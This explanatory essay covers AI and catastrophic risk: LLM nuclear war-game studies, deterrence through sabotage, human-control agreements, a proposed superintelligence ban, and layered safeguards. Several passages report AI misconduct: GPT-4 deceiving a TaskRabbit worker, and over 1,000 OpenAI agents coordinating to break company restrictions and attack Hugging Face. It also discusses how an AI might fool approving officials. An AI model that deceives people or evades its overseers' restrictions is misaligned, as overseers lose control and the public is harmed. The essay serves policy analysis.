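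Two nuclear states deter each other as long as each could still hit back after an attack. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher quoted by the World Economic Forum (2018), warned that autonomous systems "don't need to kill people to undermine stability". An AI that combined drone footage, satellite data and social media posts might locate so many of a rival's weapons that the rival feared losing all of them in a first strike. The rival would then look for ways to restore the balance, some of them dangerous.

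Suppose a state has 100 hidden launchers, and its enemy has an independent 90% chance of finding and destroying each one. On average ten survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. If better surveillance raises the chance of destroying each launcher to 99%, the chance that none survives is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A first strike that was plainly suicidal is now a gamble that a desperate leader might take, and both sides know this. In reality the chances aren't independent, and missile submarines are especially hard to find, but the example shows that a fairly small technical improvement could upset deterrence.

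A state may also fear that a rival will soon be too far ahead to catch. AI Frontiers compares AI with older arms races, in which a state could trail badly and still be safe. Germany launched 17 large warships between 1908 and 1912 while Britain launched 29, yet it fought the Royal Navy to a draw in 1916. China deters the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700. Many leaders believe that AI will be different, because a small lead might become permanent. A superintelligence could therefore contribute to a war before it existed, if a rival believed that someone was about to build it.

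### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that this fear could keep the peace. If a state seemed close to building a superintelligence, its rivals would have reason to fear that it would dominate them or lose control of the system. They could sabotage the project, for example with cyberattacks. A state that expected sabotage would have less to gain from racing ahead.

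Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist between major powers, as Cold War strategists described nuclear deterrence, and suggesting how to keep it stable. They deny advocating attacks on other countries' AI facilities.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is a fairly sympathetic critique of deterrence, which it prefers to a race because both sides slow down. But it warns that the threats could lead to military escalation, and doubts that they would permanently stop progress in AI. It also objects that if states learned to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other quiet sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

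Another weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a government retaliating against a nuclear attack is responding to something that has happened, whereas one that sabotages an AI project is acting on an estimate of what the project will soon produce. AI Frontiers argues that such estimates are much harder to make than counts of ships or warheads, and that arms races encourage exaggeration. In the 1950s, Americans believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", neither of which existed. Before the Iraq war, both the American government and Saddam Hussein made claims about weapons that turned out not to exist. A similar mistake about an AI project could lead a state to bomb a data centre and start a war over a threat that did not exist.

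### War games between language models

Most of these dangers are hard to test, but researchers have studied how models act in a crisis by having them play war games. In each game, Rivera and colleagues had one language model control all eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Besides sending messages, each nation could take up to three actions a day from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. They ran ten games for each combination of five models and three opening situations, for a total of 150.

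Each type of action has a score of 2ˣ − 4, where x rises from 1 for calming steps to 6 for nuclear ones, so a calming step counts as −2 and a nuclear strike as 60. In the neutral scenario, where no attack had taken place, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, and nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% or less of the actions GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 took. A version of GPT-4 without safety training once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its explanation, and it used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions.

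All these models are now obsolete, and the study had no human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts played American officials in a two-move crisis with China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models played the same game by simulating whole teams, 80 times for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but GPT-4 matched them on only ten and the newer GPT-4o on nine.

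The models weren't simply more warlike. They were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also keener to use a new AI weapon for targeting. Instructions could have odd effects too. When the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, although one priority was to avoid escalating the crisis. (The first was to protect American lives, which may explain it.)

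The most alarming results came in February 2026 from Kenneth Payne of King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced what it intended to do. It then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and didn't have to do what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time.

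In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a full-scale nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
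| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose one of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all its games with one. A government that had tested it only without deadlines might have concluded that it was safe.

### Why the models escalated

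Payne built accidents into the game, so that a model's nuclear-level move sometimes turned into a more extreme one. A LessWrong forum post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that these accidents could only escalate the conflict. They caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars, since it had chosen a less extreme move each time. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. But accidents can't explain all of the escalation, because they could happen only after a model chose a nuclear-level step, such as an alert.

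The scoring probably matters more. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. Under those rules, a model that used a nuclear weapon may simply have been playing well. Real leaders who break the taboo on nuclear weapons can't expect such a reliable reward.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found something similar when they put AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear powers. Players given no goals found ways to avoid war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The evidence is thin because each version was run only a few times. The players could also write their own moves, whereas Payne's models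 had to pick from a list, and League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that models escalate because of their training data. Books on nuclear strategy cover threats and resolve far more than how to accept defeat, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. The private discussions in which officials express doubts aren't in the data. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English. That fits the training explanation, since only the language changed. Goals and training could both matter, and a government that used such a system would probably give it a goal.

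A much larger study had less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 situations, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Every model chose to use nuclear force in under 2% of its answers, but chose to threaten it in between 8% and 22%.

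GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the difference between its results must come largely from how the researchers tested it. Part of it is repetition. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in

1 − 0.98¹⁶,

or about 28%, of games. GPT-5.2 did so in 64% of its games, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. The scoring and the deadlines probably account for much of the rest. Still, a small chance on each decision adds up in a long crisis.

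### What the games can tell a government

The games can show that a model is unreliable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and in the crisis scenarios all five answers matched only 43% of the time. For 24% of the crisis prompts, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and something milder in others. An official who asked only once could not tell that the model might have answered differently.

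The choice also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea and 10% for the United States. The gap may reflect the countries' different nuclear policies rather than bias, but it could mislead an analyst who uses a model to predict a rival's behaviour. Lamparth and colleagues found that, with the older models, describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what the teams did. A model like that would be little help in predicting how a particular foreign leader would act.

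These games are much harder to use for estimating how likely a real war is. Panda and Reddie argue that the games provide data about language models, not about the people who would make the decisions. A model has no city or career to lose. Human players don't risk theirs in a war game either, but they bring habits and fears from real life, and researchers can ask them afterwards why they acted as they did.

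The experiments also mostly let the model decide, while a government would be more likely to use it as an adviser. None of these studies measured whether an official would accept a reckless recommendation, dismiss it, or become a little more willing to consider a strike. The trials of AI in biology compared people who had a model with people who didn't. A similar war game, with experienced officials randomly given an AI adviser or none, would be a much better test of the danger of bad advice than another contest between models.

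For now, governments have reason to be careful even with war games that models only help to run. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no such game should inform plans or policy without a safety case that outsiders can audit. One concern is that a model may write both the players' moves and the results. In Rivera and colleagues' game, GPT-3.5 summarised the consequences of every action, so any bias it had about how conflicts develop could have affected what all the nations did next.

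### Who can order a nuclear launch

RAND's study of extinction risks found that the safeguards around nuclear command currently prevent AI from causing nuclear weapons to be used. Governments could undo this protection by changing how they run their nuclear forces. A state could give an AI authority to launch, or connect it to the systems that carry launch orders. It could also leave people formally in charge but dependent on AI warnings they couldn't independently check.

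AI Frontiers gives several reasons why no government is likely to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. An enemy might manipulate the data the AI relied on, and there is no data from past nuclear wars to train it on. Nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets chosen in advance, so AI would help armies less here than in a fast conventional battle. Authoritarian leaders are even less inclined than elected ones to give up power, and in China the authority to launch belongs to one man. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

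This argument is persuasive about the launch order in normal times. But Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more believable when an automated system backs them, because people then have less chance to relent. A government that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might find such a system attractive. The argument also applies less well to warning systems and intelligence analysis, where a leader can use AI without giving up any formal authority.

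### What the United States and China have agreed

According to Jensen and colleagues, all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The US defence authorisation law for 2025 calls for keeping a human involved in nuclear decisions. In late 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch. According to AI Frontiers, this was easy for them to agree to because neither would have considered giving AI that authority anyway.

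Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026. On November 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader agreement that would cover all military decisions, not only nuclear ones. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by superintelligence.

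That agreement is known only from Bessent's account. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks mentioned it. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) quotes China's more general account, that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

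The details matter because "involved" can describe both an officer who studies the evidence for each strike and one who only approves a long list that a computer has drawn up. American forces hit about 360 targets a day in the first four weeks of the Iran war. One officer approving them all in a 12-hour shift would have about two minutes for each target.

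## Should laws and safeguards aim at what a system can do or at what it can reach?

The agreement that Bessent described would let governments make military AI as capable as they like, and would limit only what it may decide without a person. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would do nearly the opposite by forbidding anyone to build the most capable systems, whatever access those systems had.

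The answer depends on whether a capable enough system would acquire power and resources on its own. Coxon expects that it would. If so, laws and safeguards should limit capability, because locks on laboratories and launch systems would only delay the system. Walsh thinks intelligence doesn't bring power. If he is right, companies can build very clever systems and use them for medicine, as long as somebody guards the laboratories, suppliers, networks and weapons that a harmful project would need.

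### Banning dangerous traits

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". The first sets a far lower bar than Genewein and colleagues do. The second depends on access as well as capability, because a system could plan a takeover by thinking but would need access to execute one.

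The bill would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits, which the sponsors regard as steps towards superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first, the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and mentions hacking as another. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

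On the list, one dangerous ability counts as a warning that others will follow. Ren and colleagues' correlations give that some support, as does the hacking skill that Mythos Preview developed without being trained for it. But systems nowhere near superintelligence can have these traits. GPT-4, which deceived a TaskRabbit worker in 2023, and a drug company's software that proposed a known nerve agent would both be illegal on a plain reading of the list.

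Reason makes a similar objection, noting that the sponsors themselves said when they introduced the bill that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research. The bill would therefore seem to outlaw models that people use every day. Casar presumably doesn't intend this, since he told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. A regulator might read the traits more narrowly. But violating the ban can bring up to 20 years in prison, and according to Reason the penalties cover recklessness as well as intent, so developers would want to know in advance how the traits will be read.

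The sponsors' best evidence is about control. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, points out that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. It also cites the new AI-designed viruses as a sign that AI could help make weapons that kill tens of millions. This is much weaker evidence, because those viruses infect only bacteria.

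Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) gives the bill long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, though employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a British bill has the same aim. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. If general capability is the danger, recursive self-improvement is the ability to limit first, because it produces all the others. It also seems to have started. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI used in research.

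Aguirre would also limit capability, but more selectively. He thinks the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, so a system with only one or two of these could stay legal. To enforce this, he proposes hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so governments can keep count of the chips.

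### Slowing down

Laws that name particular traits of AI systems have to be updated as the technology changes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. He would rather control the speed of progress than ban a level of ability.

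In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for pacing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was Amodei's alarm at the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. He wrote that within six to twelve months, a more capable and equally misaligned swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The swarm in this scenario gets its access by hacking, so limiting what it can reach is hard to separate from limiting what it can do.

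Amodei thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, when studying models for misalignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can act, deceive and cheat well enough to be worth studying, and he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of development, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

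*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further in November and outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace the most advanced models. Anthropic also delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

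Amodei still opposes a pause, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and because people would lose its benefits. He treats misuse separately, and thinks developers can largely determine, by choosing and testing their safeguards well, whether their systems will help anyone make a biological weapon. He concludes that the right choices can make the risks very small.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objects more specifically in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that reducing the risks to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. The group wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by hard bargaining for an international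 deal. It also modelled Anthropic's delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days. This suggests that one company can do little alone, although the model depends heavily on guesses about what its rivals will do.

### A separate threshold for each danger

Companies' own rules fall between banning capability and guarding access. Companies test a model's capabilities one field at a time and choose which safeguards to add based on the results. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has separate thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model counts as "High" in biology if it could give novices with basic training meaningful help to create a known threat, and in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that now stop people from carrying out attacks on a large scale. Google DeepMind's framework has a similar structure.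 When Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Opus 4 in 2025, it likewise focused on weapons of mass destruction rather than on harmful requests in general.

Separate thresholds make sense only if danger doesn't rise in every field at the same time, and the evidence so far mostly supports this. OpenAI's Astra models took over a hardened network on their own, while no trial has shown that a chatbot can get most novices through the laboratory work needed to produce a virus. A single rule for hacking and biology would be too strict for one or too lax for the other.

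The companies also have to list the right fields. OpenAI's framework has no threshold for bad advice during a nuclear crisis, which Slovic and Lin consider a danger of current systems. It also doesn't cover a project that needs moderate skill at hacking, persuasion and finance, but not enough to reach the threshold in any of them. The category for AI that improves AI partly fills this gap, since such a system might become dangerous in fields that nobody had thought to test. A superintelligence would pass every threshold at about the same time, so separate thresholds would have little purpose.

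A threshold is also useful only if the company acts on it. Sen. Bernie Sanders's staff collected promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause development if it outpaced their safeguards, and his office said that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep those promises. Anthropic has since delayed its next model, but it decided for itself when to stop and for how long. Casar told reporters that companies in other industries don't get to regulate themselves based on their own tolerance for risk.

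### Guarding what a system can reach

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would put most safeguards outside the model. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and organisations adapt slowly. They argue that safety depends less on a system's intelligence than on its power to change its surroundings, and that people can choose how much of that power to give it.

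Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest point is that a model often has no information about what its work is for. If a user asks for a persuasive email, the text may be the same whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. The email provider can detect that the message is going to a million strangers, and a browser can warn about the link. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want the main defences where the harm would happen. They would rather make society resilient than restrict control of AI to a few companies, because they think such restrictions are hard to enforce and leave everyone dependent on those companies.

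This works well for phishing, but slow adaptation hurts defenders too. A hospital that takes years to adopt AI may also take years to secure its network against it, while a criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea, so their essay is a better guide to today's systems than to much more capable ones.

In Luuk's formula, intelligence is useless without control, and he draws similar conclusions for very capable systems. He wants governments to audit the actions available to any AI with access to infrastructure, and to require more than one person's approval for critical actions. He thinks developers should limit models to giving advice by default, and require explicit approval, rate limits and logs for anything more. He also wants infrastructure operators to split up sensitive knowledge and bring back deliberate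 delays. Luuk calls this putting "physics in the loop", and the simplest example is a physical key, which can't be turned by sending a message.

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of fooling any one official, and an action needs three independent approvals. Its chance of fooling all three is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. If it could try 1,000 times, it would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, but officials it failed to fool would have raised the alarm long before then. The approvals lose most of their value if all three officials rely on the same AI summary.

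Luuk concedes that his approach is weakest where everything is digital, as with automated bank transfers or changes to cloud computers that need only a password. He also considers the objection that every complex system has a flaw somewhere and a superintelligence will find it. He accepts that if this were true, controls would ultimately be futile and only alignment would help. He replies that the system must also be able to exploit the flaw before anyone responds. This matters for AISI's test, in which the models broke into a well-built network that nobody was watching.

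Luuk argues against limiting a system's intelligence. If the system improves very fast, nobody can reduce its intelligence in time, and if it improves slowly, there is also time to restrict its access instead. This is a fair criticism of plans to weaken a system that is already running, but not of the bill or Aguirre's caps, which would apply before anyone had trained the system. Luuk's other objection is harder to answer. A developer who makes a weaker system leaves someone else free to make the stronger one, so a limit on capability has to bind nearly everyone.

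### When one success is enough

Bostrom stated this worry in general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, humanity will eventually draw a black ball unless it leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition", meaning that states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve global problems together, and some people would be willing to destroy civilisation. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true.

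If n people could attempt an attack in a given year, and each has the same independent chance p of making one that succeeds, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Here p includes the chance that the person wants to do it at all, which for almost everyone is close to zero. With invented values, the results are:

| Number of capable people | Chance of an attack, p = 1 in a million | Chance of an attack, p = 1 in 100 million |
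|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | 9.5% |

The danger rises from one row of the table to the next only because more people are able to act, not because anyone becomes more malicious. Even the 1% annual chance in the third row adds up to about 26% over 30 years. The formula assumes that people act independently, but attackers copy one another, and governments usually tighten security after a first attack or a near miss.

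A law can reduce n by keeping the ability rare, or reduce p by making each attempt harder. If an attack needs scarce equipment, guarding the equipment does both. If it needs only common materials, guarding access means watching a great many people. Bostrom imagines an extreme version in which everyone wears a device that monitors them continuously. He doesn't recommend building this now, but the example shows that guarding access can restrict freedom more than banning a technology would.

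The table leaves out defenders, who would have the same AI. Amodei expects it to be among the best tools against careless or malicious systems. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, that when both sides get better at finding software flaws, attackers may gain first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side independently finds a share f of them. The number that attackers find and defenders miss is on average

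100 × f × (1 − f).

If a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find a tenth of them, the attacker will find on average 9 that the defender misses. That number rises to 25 if each finds half, then falls to 9 if each finds nine tenths and to about 1 at 99%. Improving both sides equally therefore makes the program less safe for a while and then much safer, provided that people install the repairs, though one remaining flaw can still be enough to break in.

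A company can repair a program and send the update to everyone overnight, but defenders who discover a weakness in the human immune system still have to make a vaccine or a filter and get it to billions of people. The same AI may therefore help defenders more in software than in biology in the long run, even though it is most dangerous in software now.

### Layers against a biological attack

An attacker needs only one success, but each attempt may have to get past many barriers, any one of which can stop it. Analysts at RAND built a plan on this idea in a report released in August 2026. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), published in October, describes the plan's nine overlapping defences, grouped into four classes. They are meant to prevent the release of a weapon that would cause a disaster about ten times the scale of Covid or worse.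 They complement Kaelber's advice to prepare for outbreaks of known viruses, since RAND's analysts say little about what to do after a release.

If each of nine layers independently stopped only 40% of attempts, about 1% (0.6⁹) would get through all nine. That would be enough to move from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one. But an attacker who can avoid one layer can often avoid several. If only three of the nine affected a government with its own laboratories and suppliers, 22% of its attempts would get through.

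The analysts sorted attackers into six types, from individuals with few resources to states nearly as advanced as the United States. Cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker but mostly won't block a state. Others can still deter a state, because it has cities and an economy to lose. Groups with a strong ideology are often hard to deter but easier to disrupt. A law that only restricted AI models, or one that relied on retaliation, would therefore fail to stop some of these attackers.

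The analysts also want AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies to pool their warning signs, which can look like noise to any one of them. Suppose three organisations each find 1% of the same million harmless customers suspicious. Each would flag 10,000 people, far too many to investigate. If the signs were independent, only about one person would be on all three lists. Real lists would overlap more, because an honest virologist may alarm all three organisations. Sharing customers' data also has risks.

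Two of the plan's limits matter for the choice between restricting what a system can do and restricting what it can reach. Several of the defences weaken if the United States adopts them alone. The hardest ones to build would take more than four years, so somebody has to keep the danger low until then.

### How long can companies restrict their best models?

For now, much of that job falls to the companies that decide who may use their strongest models. Anthropic, for example, sells Mythos only to approved organisations. These limits work only while nobody offers the same ability without restrictions. On December 3, 2026, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from test scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model sold to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

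A model first beat AISI's small, weakly defended network in April. If open-weight models stayed as far behind in cybersecurity as they had been, one of similar ability would appear by October or November. An open-weight model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra would follow around the middle of 2027, and anyone who downloaded it could try to remove its safeguards.

These dates are rough. Test scores may not track the skills that matter most in an attack, and a large model needs expensive computers to run. The companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so open-weight models are further behind the best models than behind the best released ones. Developers of open-weight models could filter out dangerous biology, as O'Brien and colleagues did, which might make the gap longer in biology than elsewhere. But all of them would have to agree to do this, since one unfiltered release would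 undo the effect.

A six-month head start is useful for software, because defenders who get a model first can find and repair many flaws before others have the same tool. It is far too short for biology, where the hardest of RAND's defences would take at least seven times as long to build as the gap in cybersecurity lasts. A slowdown by the leading companies wouldn't lengthen the head start unless their followers slowed down too. If the leaders stopped for three months and their followers kept going at the same pace, the three-month gap would close. The followers might slow down, because they learn partly from the leaders, but the chance that they would catch up is a strong reason for Lifland and his colleagues to want an international agreement.

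Safeguards at laboratories and suppliers remain useful after a model becomes public. A supplier that checks its customers can turn away someone with a downloaded model as easily as someone with a subscription. Biology is therefore the best case for restricting access to laboratories and supplies, and the restrictions would be worthwhile even if a superintelligence took decades to arrive. In cybersecurity, there may be no supplier to refuse an attacker, and the attacker can use the model's skill to get past security measures. Limiting or delaying what models can do makes most sense there, at least until the people who run important networks have used the same models to fix weaknesses in those networks.
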